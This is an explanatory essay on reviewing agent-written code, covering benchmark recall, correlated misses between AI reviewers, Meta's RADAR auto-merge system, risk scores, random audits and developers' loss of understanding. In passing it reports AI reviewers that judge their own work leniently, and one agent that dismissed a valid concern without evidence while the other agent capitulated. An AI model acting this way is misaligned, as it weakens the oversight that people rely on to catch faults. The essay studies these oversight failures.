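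Yang and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for other features of the changes, human reviewers were better at catching maintainability problems and agents better at catching severe bugs. This difference may partly explain why an older model, ChatGPT-4, did much worse in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026). On 240 pull requests, it suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers did but found only 10% of the issues they had raised.

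### Why recall says nothing about false alarms

CRBugBench measures recall, the share of known bugs that a reviewer finds. Each task has one known bug, and other findings don't affect the score. If an agent posts five findings on each of 100 changes and identifies the known bug in 72 of the changes, its recall is 72%, whether the other 428 findings are all real faults that people had overlooked or all wrong.

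An agent can therefore raise its recall by reporting more findings. Opus 5 posted nearly three times as many findings per review as Opus 4.6. When only the first finding in each review is counted, Opus 5 identified 42% of the bugs and Opus 4.6 identified 36%, a much smaller gap than when the first five are counted. Opus 5 is clearly the better reviewer, but a team that used it would have more comments to check.

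This difficulty predates the current agents. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, which wrote critiques of code, including code in which contractors had planted bugs. The paper notes that longer critiques tend to score better for finding bugs, so the contractors rated invented bugs and nitpicks separately. According to Trębacz and colleagues, CriticGPT shaped OpenAI's later work but was unsuitable for deployment.

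For the reviewer that OpenAI did deploy, Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some recall to reduce false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They consider a finding worth posting when this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking a finding takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. Checking a finding with a 30% chance of being right saves 4.5 minutes on average (0.3 × 60 − 10 − 0.7 × 5). At 20%, it loses two minutes. If the bug could expose private notes, catching it saves far more than an hour, and even a 5% chance may be worth checking.

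At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This is some evidence that the comments were useful, but an author can accept a wrong suggestion or ignore a right one, and a coding agent handling the comments may simply do whatever they suggest. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its code review service. That figure measures how much the reviewer comments rather than how often it is right.

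A model can also correctly reject code but misidentify the bug. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o described the symptom correctly for 98.2% of the faulty programs in one benchmark but named the right type of bug for only 59.1%. A developer who relies on a wrong explanation may leave the bug in place.

### How an AI review changes a person's review

Yang and colleagues estimate that human reviewers and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the public bugs. The benchmark was built so that people had caught every bug in one half and none in the other, so the estimate adds the bugs Opus 5 caught in the second half to the 50% that people caught. The estimate assumes that people would review just as well after seeing Opus 5's findings.

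A controlled study that they cite, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), suggests otherwise. In it, 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience carried out 72 reviews of small programs, each of which contained faults planted by the researchers. In a third of the reviews the developer started without an existing review, in a third with one by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and in a third with one that listed every planted fault and supposedly came from an AI tool.

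Developers who started from the ChatGPT review reported more issues than those who worked alone, 11.8 on average against 7.7. The extra issues were mostly minor. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted faults, which independent developers rated as the most severe issues. ChatGPT's reviews had already identified 42% of the planted faults on average, so the developers who started from them found few more. They kept 89% of what ChatGPT had reported and mostly commented on the places it had flagged, whereas developers working alone commented on a wider range of lines.

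Neither kind of AI review saved a significant amount of time, even when it listed every planted fault, because developers still had to understand and check each comment. With 24 reviews in each group, the study could have missed a moderate saving. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* surveyed 2,590 developers and similarly found no link between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with changes.

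GPT-4 is far behind current models, and a better model would give people a better list of faults to start from. Developers given the complete list usually reported all the planted faults. But a stronger model doesn't remove people's tendency to look where the comments are, and may strengthen it as they come to trust the tool. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own comments. This protects the person's independent judgement but can't save them time.

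### What a second AI reviewer adds

If people can't read everything, a team might add another AI reviewer. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 28% of bugs, as Opus 5 did on the public tasks. If their misses are independent, both miss 7.8% (0.28 × 0.28). As with separate test authors, though, real misses overlap. When the misses have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the share that both miss is

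0.28² + *r* × 0.28 × 0.72

| Correlation between misses | Bugs that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 17.9% | 36% |
| 1 | 28.0% | 0% |

With a correlation of 0.5, more than twice as many bugs get past both reviewers as would if their misses were independent. The second reviewer is still useful, but it catches only half as many of the first one's misses as an independent reviewer would.

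Long before language models, the Knight–Leveson experiment found that programs people had written independently from the same specification often failed in the same way, as *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that two language models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. As reviewers, better models may therefore miss fewer bugs, but a larger share of the bugs they miss may be the same.

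### Whether a fresh session helps

Models tend to be lenient when they review their own work in the session where they produced it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches and rate how likely they were to be correct. In a fresh session, models rated a correct patch above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated the patch later in the same conversation, and to 89% when they did so in the same response. Telling a model that it had written the code was not enough to cause the effect. The leniency seems to come from the conversation, so reviewing the code in a new one is an easy remedy.

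But a fresh session doesn't give the model new knowledge. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 short pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude did not find significantly more errors in a fresh session than in the original one. The errors it found in each were mostly the same, and they overlapped about as much as those found in two fresh sessions.

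The LeadDev figure of 47% doesn't distinguish between these arrangements. Some of those organisations may have an agent approve its own work at the end of a session, and others may start a separate reviewer that sees only the change.

### Whether another company's model helps

In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, one fresh Claude review and one review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 42.7%. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Both missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. The correlation between their misses was roughly 0.3.

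The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models, since the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews. The headline comparison also used one of the more favourable pairings, and other mixed pairs found as little as 44.7%. An automatic scoring program that nobody had checked by hand determined which errors counted as found. Under a third of either model's findings matched a planted error, though some of the others may have been real faults.

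*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers that could rewrite the code. Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 competition problems, and each model then reviewed both sets without running any code.

| Writer | Correct without review | After Claude's review | After Codex's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
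| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude improved Codex's programs more than Codex itself did, but Codex made Claude's programs worse, repairing three faulty ones and breaking 13 correct ones. A second model from another company therefore isn't automatically a safeguard, particularly if it is weaker at the task and its corrections go straight into the code. Rerunning the tests after each correction would have caught at least some of the new errors.

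In CRBugBench, a more realistic comparison, Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three independent reviews, either all from GPT-5.6 Sol or from three different models, including one from Anthropic. The same-model reviews found 68.0% of the bugs that people had caught before the merge and 53.6% of those caught afterwards. The mixed reviews found 66.8% and 52.8%, so mixing companies brought no advantage. Three reviews of either kind beat a single GPT-5.6 Sol review by only a few points and cost more than three times as much.

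Xu and Chen's pilot is too small to change this conclusion. In 20 paired turns, one company's agent completed a task and another company's agent reviewed the answer. Eight of the reviews contained a finding that mattered, which is consistent with a true rate from 19% to 64%. Another AI model decided which findings mattered, and Xu develops the product that ran the reviews. The pilot didn't include a second review by a model from the company whose agent completed the task, so it can't show whether using a different company's reviewer made any difference.

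AI reviewers that talk to each other can lose their independence. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes a case in which one agent approved a change and a second raised a real concern about it. The first dismissed the concern without citing any code, and the second gave in. Across 100 pull requests, two agents discussing a change matched human reviewers' comments less well than a single agent did. When the agents had to cite code in disagreements about a finding, the two-agent method performed best of those tested. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the improvement did not require a different model.

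Giving an AI reviewer different information may help more than changing the model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* cites an industrial system that based its AI reviews on human-written specifications, which increased developers' adoption of the suggestions by 90.9% compared with an ordinary AI reviewer. Higher adoption doesn't prove that the suggestions were right, but a specification can supply facts that no model could find in the code, such as the promise about backups.

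## Deciding which changes a person should read

Even with review agents, a team that can't read every change must choose which ones people will read. That choice should depend on how likely a change is to contain a fault, how much harm the fault would do if it were missed, how easily the team could undo that harm, and how likely a person is to notice the fault by reading.

One change to the note-taking service corrects a spelling mistake on the recycle-bin page. Another is a database migration, a script that runs once on the live database and moves every deleted note into a separate table. An error in the spelling correction takes minutes to fix, but a faulty migration could lose notes or attach them to the wrong owner, and going back to the old code wouldn't repair the data.

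With some invented figures, it is possible to estimate how much time reading each change saves.

| | Spelling correction | Database migration |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that a reader notices it | 90% | 50% |
| Work to repair the harm | 10 minutes | 40 hours |
| Average repair work that reading saves | 5 seconds | 60 minutes |
| Time needed to read the change | 1 minute | 40 minutes |

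The saving is the product of the first three rows. For the migration, it is 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 hours, or one hour. This figure understates the case for reading the migration, because no amount of work can recover a lost note.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. If a settings file says to keep deleted notes for 30 days, changing "30" to "3" removes only one character, but that night the erasure job would delete about four weeks of notes that users could still have restored. According to Meta (2025), configuration changes are a large source of the company's production incidents, though code changes cause more. Even a wording fix can matter if it promises that "erase" includes backups.

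Reading a change is sometimes the wrong way to check it. If a migration would lock the live database for an hour because a table has millions of rows, few people would see that in the script, but a rehearsal on a copy of the database would reveal it.

Reviewers used to judge the chance of a fault partly by who had written the code. One developer told Newman and colleagues that this no longer works, and that every change now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". Few teams have the time to review every change that closely.

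### How Meta merges changes that nobody has read

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that over one year, the average change that a person merged grew by 105.9% in significant lines. Changes per developer per month grew by 51%, and the researchers attribute more than 80% of that increase to agents. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer's monthly output in lines roughly tripled (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

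Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which merges some changes without a human reader and sends the rest to people. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a function that nothing uses any more. The change goes through these steps:

1. **Eligibility.** RADAR checks where the change came from. Meta's agents do much of their routine work from runbooks, which are stored prompts for one kind of edit. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. It also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Some code always goes to people, including open-source code and code that falls under financial-reporting rules.
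2. **Risk score.** A model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident and ranks it against other changes. Runbooks on an approved list pass if the change is among the safest 50%. For other AI sources the limit is the safest 20%, and for code that people wrote it is normally the safest 5%.
3. **Review agent.** A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe categories, such as removing unused code or adding tests, or risky ones, such as logic errors and security weaknesses. It accepts the change only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
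4. **Deterministic checks.** The usual automated checks have to give acceptable results. For human-written code, RADAR also rejects changes that contain certain phrases or touch files on a blocklist.
5. **Landing.** The change merges after a set delay, during which a person can still reject it.

A change that fails any step goes to a human reviewer. If RADAR verifies a change that a person wrote, that person can merge it at once and have a colleague review it later. Such changes can skip the later review if they meet stricter criteria.

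The thresholds are stricter for people than for approved runbooks. This makes sense because a runbook repeats one narrow task and has a record that Meta can check, while a human-written change could be anything. Some programs face even fewer checks because they make a fixed mechanical edit, such as reorganising import statements, without using a language model. Once people approve such a program, its changes skip the risk score and the review agent.

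Each organisation within Meta sets its own thresholds, and one of them effectively ignores the risk score for automated changes and relies on the review agent. That is a lot to trust an agent with, given how many known bugs even the best models missed in CRBugBench. The paper doesn't report how often a change with a confidence of 8 is faulty.

### What RADAR's results can and can't show

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, or 62%. At its peak it reviewed about 25,000 a day. People reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and their rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high.

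RADAR picks changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so its incident rate would be low even if the review agent approved every change. Its low rate therefore doesn't mean that it reviews code fifty times better than people do.

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier test of the risk score, in which several models were applied to 181,052 changes at Meta from 2023. Of these changes, 305 had caused severe incidents. The model then in use placed 84.6% of those 305 in the riskiest half of all changes, and the best proposed replacement placed 88.5% there. The safest half therefore contained 11.5% to 15.4% of them, so its incident rate was between an eighth and a fifth of the rate in the riskier half. Sorting alone produces that difference, and RADAR's eligibility rules then remove more of the dangerous changes. Most of RADAR's thresholds are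 also stricter than 50%.

Selection may not explain the whole difference, but these data can't separate its effect from that of review quality. Meta could separate them by also sending a random sample of the approved changes to people. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random. They report that experts examined every incident, and a footnote seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught the fault in any of them. That would be reassuring, but it is a judgement made in hindsight about the company's own system. The paper also calculates both rates from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it passed to people, so the rates for the changes RADAR merged itself could differ.

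The evidence for loosening the thresholds is weaker. When Meta moved a limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%, but the paper doesn't include the earlier rate. The revert and incident rates give no sign of a disaster, but they cover the whole rollout without separating the periods before and after the change, so they can't show that the looser limit was as safe as the old one.

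One of the paper's headline results is that RADAR cut the median time from publishing a change to closing it by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reads this as 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70% (1 − 1/3.3). It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%. The paper doesn't give the times themselves. It also reports that the median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%.

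### What a risk score does for human readers

RADAR uses the score to decide which changes people can skip, but a team can also use it to decide which to read first. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose a team has 1,000 changes, 10 of them harmful, and its readers spot the fault in half of the harmful changes they read.

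| Changes that people read | Harmful ones among them | Harmful ones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 that the score flags | 6 | 3 |
| 100 at random | 1 | 0.5 |
| All 1,000 | 10 | 5 |

Choosing changes by score stops six times as many harmful changes as reading at random for the same amount of time. The team would have to read 600 changes at random to stop three harmful ones. But seven of the ten harmful changes still get through, because people read three without noticing the fault and nobody reads the other four.

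The 60% is an illustration, and the measured results from 2024 were lower. The 10% of changes that Meta's existing model ranked as riskiest contained 27.9% of the incidents, and the replacement model's riskiest 10% contained 42.3%. Reading the flagged 100 would therefore stop 1.4 or 2.1 harmful changes, still about three to four times as many as reading 100 at random.

Harmful changes were also much rarer at Meta than one in 100. The tenth of the test data that the better model rated riskiest contained about 18,100 changes, 129 of which caused incidents. A reviewer would have to read about 140 flagged changes for each harmful one. This is likely to get reviewers into the habit of approving changes without looking, so warnings should also include the reason a change looks risky.

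*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar model at Amazon's Prime Video, intended to decide which changes could go out during live events. Of the changes the model flagged, 92.6% were risky. It flagged 78.8% of all the risky changes and missed about one in five. These figures aren't comparable with Meta's, because risky changes may have been much more common in the test data.

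A small team can't copy either system. Abreu and colleagues trained their models on 855,282 changes, including 1,981 that had caused incidents, while the note-taking team might have had three incidents. The team can still borrow the signals that Meta's older model used, such as whether a file has caused an incident before, how many files the change touches and whether the code belongs to a critical service. A simple rule could send every change to permissions, migrations, settings or the erasure job to a person. Meta once froze code by file location in this way and found it imprecise, since even an edit to a comment in a risky file counted as risky, but reading a few harmless comment edits takes a small team little time.

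Who reads a change also matters. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5% at Meta. It tested adding a reviewer chosen by a recommendation model. Developers who tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one got a warning, which they could override by giving a reason. The extra reviewer led to more comments and revisions, and 9.56% more changes ended up below the high-risk threshold, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. This is better evidence than RADAR's because the extra reviewer was assigned at random. However, a lower risk score doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents, since a developer can make a change look safer without removing the fault.

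### Random audits of the changes nobody flagged

In the example with 1,000 changes, four of the 900 that the score did not flag are harmful. If people read only flagged changes, the team won't find out about those four until something breaks. Some faults, such as the missing owner check, never visibly break anything, so they may not enter the incident records. A score trained on those records won't flag similar faults in later changes.

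The score can also become less accurate without anyone noticing. Meta's 2024 models learned from changes made before coding agents were common. The older model also used the author's experience with the file as a signal, which means little when an agent wrote the code. An author in a hurry might also avoid a high score by splitting a risky change into five small ones that each pass.

People should also read a random sample of the unflagged changes. A program should draw the sample after each change is finished, so that neither the author nor the agent knows in advance which ones a person will read.

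An audit like this catches few harmful changes directly. If the team reads 50 of the 900 unflagged changes each week, the sample contains 0.22 harmful changes on average, and readers who notice half of them stop one about every nine weeks. The same hours spent on flagged changes would stop far more. But the audit lets the team estimate how many harmful changes the score misses, which they can't do by reading flagged changes.

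Even that estimate needs a large sample. If readers check 300 unflagged changes and find nothing, the rate of harmful changes they would have noticed could still be about 1%. Since they notice only half, the true rate could be 2%, or 18 in 900, which is more than the team thought it had in total. Finding nothing in an audit of this size therefore shows only that the score isn't badly broken.

Auditors can learn more from the same number of changes by recording lesser faults, which are more common, and comparing how often they occur in flagged and unflagged code. They can also run the code rather than only read it. The team can plant a few known faults to measure how many its readers miss, though it has to make sure that none gets merged. When an audit finds a serious fault, the team should search for others like it, because one in a small sample probably means there are more.

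### Graduated oversight in regulated fields

A risk score mostly measures how likely a change is to cause trouble, but regulators tend to care more about what the code does. For example, the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight when a bank uses AI for functions such as opening accounts and approving credit or withdrawals.

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) applies the same idea to code that agents write for such functions. It sorts each task by four properties, which determine how much a person has to do: whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether the bank can reverse the change without harming customers, and how sensitive the data is.

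| Tier | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approves the approach before the agent writes code, then authorises the release | Changing the threshold for approving credit |
| 2 | Authorises the release after the agent has written and tested the code | Updating the transfer page in the banking app |
| 3 | Steps in only if monitoring finds a problem | Adding a field to an internal log |

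The records for all three tiers include the classification, the agent's work, the tests and the security scans. For Tiers 1 and 2, they also include the reviewer's identity and a signed authorisation, so an inspector can later see who was responsible. Only the top tier, where a mistake would matter most, combines plan approval with review afterwards.

The published rules are supposed to send a task to tier 1 whenever its classification is too uncertain, but they don't always do so. The rule that assigns customer-facing code to tier 2 comes before the one that checks for uncertainty, so customer-facing changes go to tier 2 even when their classification is too uncertain. Checking for uncertainty first would fix this.

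The conditions for moving a type of task to a less strict tier also seem too easy to meet. One is at least 20 releases in a row without a problem, but a process that fails one time in ten has a 12% chance of 20 successes in a row (0.9²⁰). Another is that reviewers reject fewer than 5% of the changes, which would also be true if they were rubber-stamping them. Kang does suggest tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers modify something, which would help to detect rubber-stamping. The bank's compliance staff must also agree to the move.

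Kang estimates that this system would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of unrestricted agents, based on assumptions about how much work falls into each tier and how much each tier slows it down. No bank has tried the system, and no regulator has confirmed that it meets the rules. The tiers are still a useful way to sort changes outside banking. A health service could put dosage calculations in tier 1, and the note-taking team could do the same with anything that permanently erases notes.

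### What reviewers say would help

Newman and colleagues asked developers how AI had changed their reviewing and what made it more manageable. They interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads, then surveyed 2,590 people at the same company who had recently commented on code. About 9% of those they invited took part.

Reviewers shifted their attention towards design and intent partly because AI tools removed many small faults before a person saw the code, and partly because some reviewers no longer had time for the details. Among survey respondents, 56% said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem, and 15% disagreed. In addition, 44% said that code authors now discussed designs with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed.

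The most common burden was changes that were too large, which 47% of respondents said they met at least half the time. Sixty percent said this happened more often since AI, and 13% said it happened less often. Many felt pressure to review faster (41% at least half the time) or reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to (35%). Nearly half (49%) said that authors who could not explain or justify their own changes had become more common, while 26% said they had become less common.

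More people said that descriptions without the necessary context had become rarer (47%) than more common (20%), presumably because agents write descriptions readily. People were evenly split on whether inadequate testing had become rarer or more common.

Respondents then chose up to two strategies that had helped most, from those they had used or seen in use. The last column divides the second by the first to adjust for how many respondents could have chosen each strategy.

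| Strategy | Had used or seen it | Picked it as most helpful | Share of those with experience of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| The team documents unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% | 59% |
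| A change must be ready before anyone reviews it | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| The team blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge and tools | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| Better tools for choosing which changes to review first | 17% | 8% | 47% |

Self-review and context on intent do well either way. Training looks much better in the last column, but few people had experienced it, and the percentages are rounded. People who had seen only one or two strategies would also tend to pick those. Tools for choosing which changes to review first did less well than one might expect from the argument for risk-based review, perhaps because most current tools don't work very well.

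AI review was not linked to an easier workload on any of the study's four measures, and people who had used it themselves reported slightly more trouble keeping up. This doesn't show that AI review makes things worse, since reviewers probably turn to AI because they are overloaded. In fact, 78% said that it improved the quality of their reviews and 68% that it made them faster, though the queue can still grow when each review takes less time.

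These rankings measure what people found helpful, and nobody tested whether the strategies caught more faults or saved time. Reviewers could like a self-review step because it moves work to the author. It would still be worth testing, because an author who has to read the change first may be able to explain it.

### Showing reviewers evidence that suits the task

Reviewers wanted more context on intent, but most review tools show them a list of changed lines. Wang and colleagues argue in their position paper that the evidence an agent gives for its work should depend on the task and on who is checking it. The agent might summarize the main steps of a data-processing program, including how it handled missing values, or show the rendered page if it built a web page.

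In the note-taking service, a screenshot of the recycle-bin page is enough to check a spelling correction. For the migration, a reviewer would learn more from a trial run on a copy of the database, with each user's number of notes before and after. For the restore function, the most useful evidence is the result of a test in which a user tries to restore a note that belongs to someone else, because a screenshot would look the same even if the owner check were missing.

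Wang and colleagues define verifiability as how closely a person's judgement of the work agrees with the truth. A simple experiment could measure this by having reviewers judge the same correct and faulty changes with different kinds of evidence, but the paper is a proposal and doesn't include one.

Meta has built a tool along these lines, called ARCTIC. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes how it shows a summary of what the developer wanted, a score for how far the code departs from it, and a ranked list of the places that most need human attention. One model describes what the code does without access to the request, and another compares that description with the developer's intent to calculate the score. If the developer had asked for a restore function that only owners can use, and the first model described one that restores notes for any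 logged-in user, the mismatch would reveal the missing check.

The ranked list is not yet good enough to replace reading the rest. In a test on 208 changes with known problems, at least one of the five highest-ranked places matched a real defect in 9.8% of the changes, compared with 3.0% for Meta's previous AI reviewer.

The score for departures from intent seems more useful. Authors who saw it brought their next version closer to their intent, by 5.76 points more on a 100-point scale than authors who did not. But the authors who saw the score had chosen to use the new interface, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

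Meta also let some authors approve their own changes when ARCTIC found no problems. Maddila and colleagues report that none of these changes had a defect attributed to it, but people reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The paper doesn't give the number of self-approved changes, so the difference could be due to chance. Self-approval could also let through faults that somebody catches soon after the merge. People revert changes for many reasons, so Meta would have to examine the individual reverts to find out.

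Better displays won't satisfy everyone, because some reviewers also want to know who is accountable for a change. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that passing tests and a plausible explanation were not enough to make respondents trust AI-written code. They also wanted a clearer link to a person who had verified the code and to someone responsible for maintaining it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* collects similar requests, including evidence specific to each change's risk and a rule that sends the change to the code's owner. For the migration, that could mean attaching the results of the trial run and the name of the person who will be on call when the script runs on the live database.

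## Whether reviewers still understand the code

If the migration goes wrong, the person on call can do little unless they know how the service stores its notes. Judging a plan, writing a rule about the notes table and rating the risk of a change all require the same knowledge. Developers used to gain it by writing code and reading their colleagues' changes, but agents now do much of that work. Shifting people's attention from code to plans, rules and risk ratings could therefore make them worse at judging plans, writing rules and rating risk.

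People can lose three things. A developer can lose the skill of debugging, or never learn it, which affects every project they work on. A team of skilled developers can lose its shared picture of its system and forget, for example, that search reads a separate index. The record of why people made certain choices can also disappear, so that nobody knows whether, say, a 30-day limit in the code came from a promise to users or an agent's guess. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls the loss of shared understanding cognitive debt and the loss of recorded reasons intent debt. A team can rebuild its picture of the system by studying the code, but a reason nobody wrote down may be impossible to recover.

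### What people know about code an agent wrote

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game, a variant of noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code and could see only any code included in the question.

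| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of your code for? | 63% | 86% |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the first question, so the agent users barely recognised their own code. They predicted the effect of a change about as well as the chatbot users did, but the researchers suspect those questions were too easy.

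The students then had 20 minutes to add a new winning rule, coloured symbols and a reset button, and this time they all used the chatbot. After adjustment for prior knowledge, students who had earlier used the agent scored 4 percentage points higher, but the plausible range ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. In the researchers' model, starting with better code raised the agent users' scores by about 18 points, and understanding it less lowered them by about 20. These two estimates are only suggestive, because the researchers assigned the tools at random but not the students' level of understanding.

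These were students using GPT-4.1, an old model, on a tiny program. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested something closer to what a reviewer does. Its 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with an AI chat, and read only the description of a third task. The researchers then planted four faults in each piece the participant had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

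| | Written alone | Written with AI chat | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of reported faults that were false alarms | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The AI chat cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15. If each search for a fault then took 30 seconds longer, about 20 searches would cancel out the time saved. The missed faults are more worrying, since participants overlooked 20% of them in code they had written with AI and 11.5% in code they had written alone. The difference between these two conditions was only just statistically significant, on a measure that combined speed and faults found. Both differed much more clearly from unseen code. Someone reviewing a colleague's change is probably closest to the unseen-code condition, whether an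 agent or the colleague wrote it. But when an agent wrote it, the colleague who submitted it may no longer be much better placed than the reviewer to find faults.

Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025) similarly found in *Faster but Not Wiser* that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, helped students perform better on tasks in codebases they had inherited but did not help them understand the code better. After writing code, students who understood more went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as those who understood less.

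### Whether people still learn the skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, run for Anthropic, in which 52 developers did two tasks with Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

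The largest gap was in questions about debugging, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and the researchers think this is how they learned. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed over all the coding averaged 39% on the quiz and took 19.5 minutes. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and took 22 minutes. These groups are tiny, and people who ask about concepts may be keener to learn. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link. It also says agents will probably have a larger effect than the chat assistant in the experiment, though the study didn't test this.

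All these experiments measured understanding soon after the work, and none followed a professional team for months. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. 82% said they spent less time writing code, and their focus had shifted towards checking it. The questionnaires also asked about skills, but the paper doesn't report those answers, which would in any case be the engineers' impressions and not test results.

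Other surveys show that professionals have noticed the problem. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and 93.1% agreed that AI had solved a problem for them that they couldn't explain afterwards. A developer could agree after one such occasion, so the figure doesn't measure how often it happens. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge, but nearly all of them also said that AI had helped them learn. The same person may learn a new library faster with AI and get worse at debugging without it.

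### How a team loses its picture of the system

Storey describes a student team whose progress stalled in the eighth week of a course because simple changes kept breaking distant parts of their product. The students blamed messy code, but when questioned further, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

Normally, no single developer understands a whole system. A team can work safely as long as somebody understands each part and the others know whom to ask. Code review used to help by giving each change a second person who understood it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report that 40.1% of agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who ran the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. If that developer only skimmed the change, the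 team may have nobody to ask about it.

Their main contribution is a theory of how AI changes code review, based on what practitioners write about it. A language model labelled the claims in a random sample of 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, and the researchers used those labels to work out which factors people believe affect which others. The theory has 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

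One of its loops would be self-reinforcing, because more code leads to shallower review, so reviewers learn less about the system and are less effective in their next review. The theory also raises a direct objection to front-loading. It predicts that the more reviewers concentrate on intent and architecture, the less of the code they will understand, even if they review carefully. A developer who approves a good plan for restoring notes may never learn how the restore function works.

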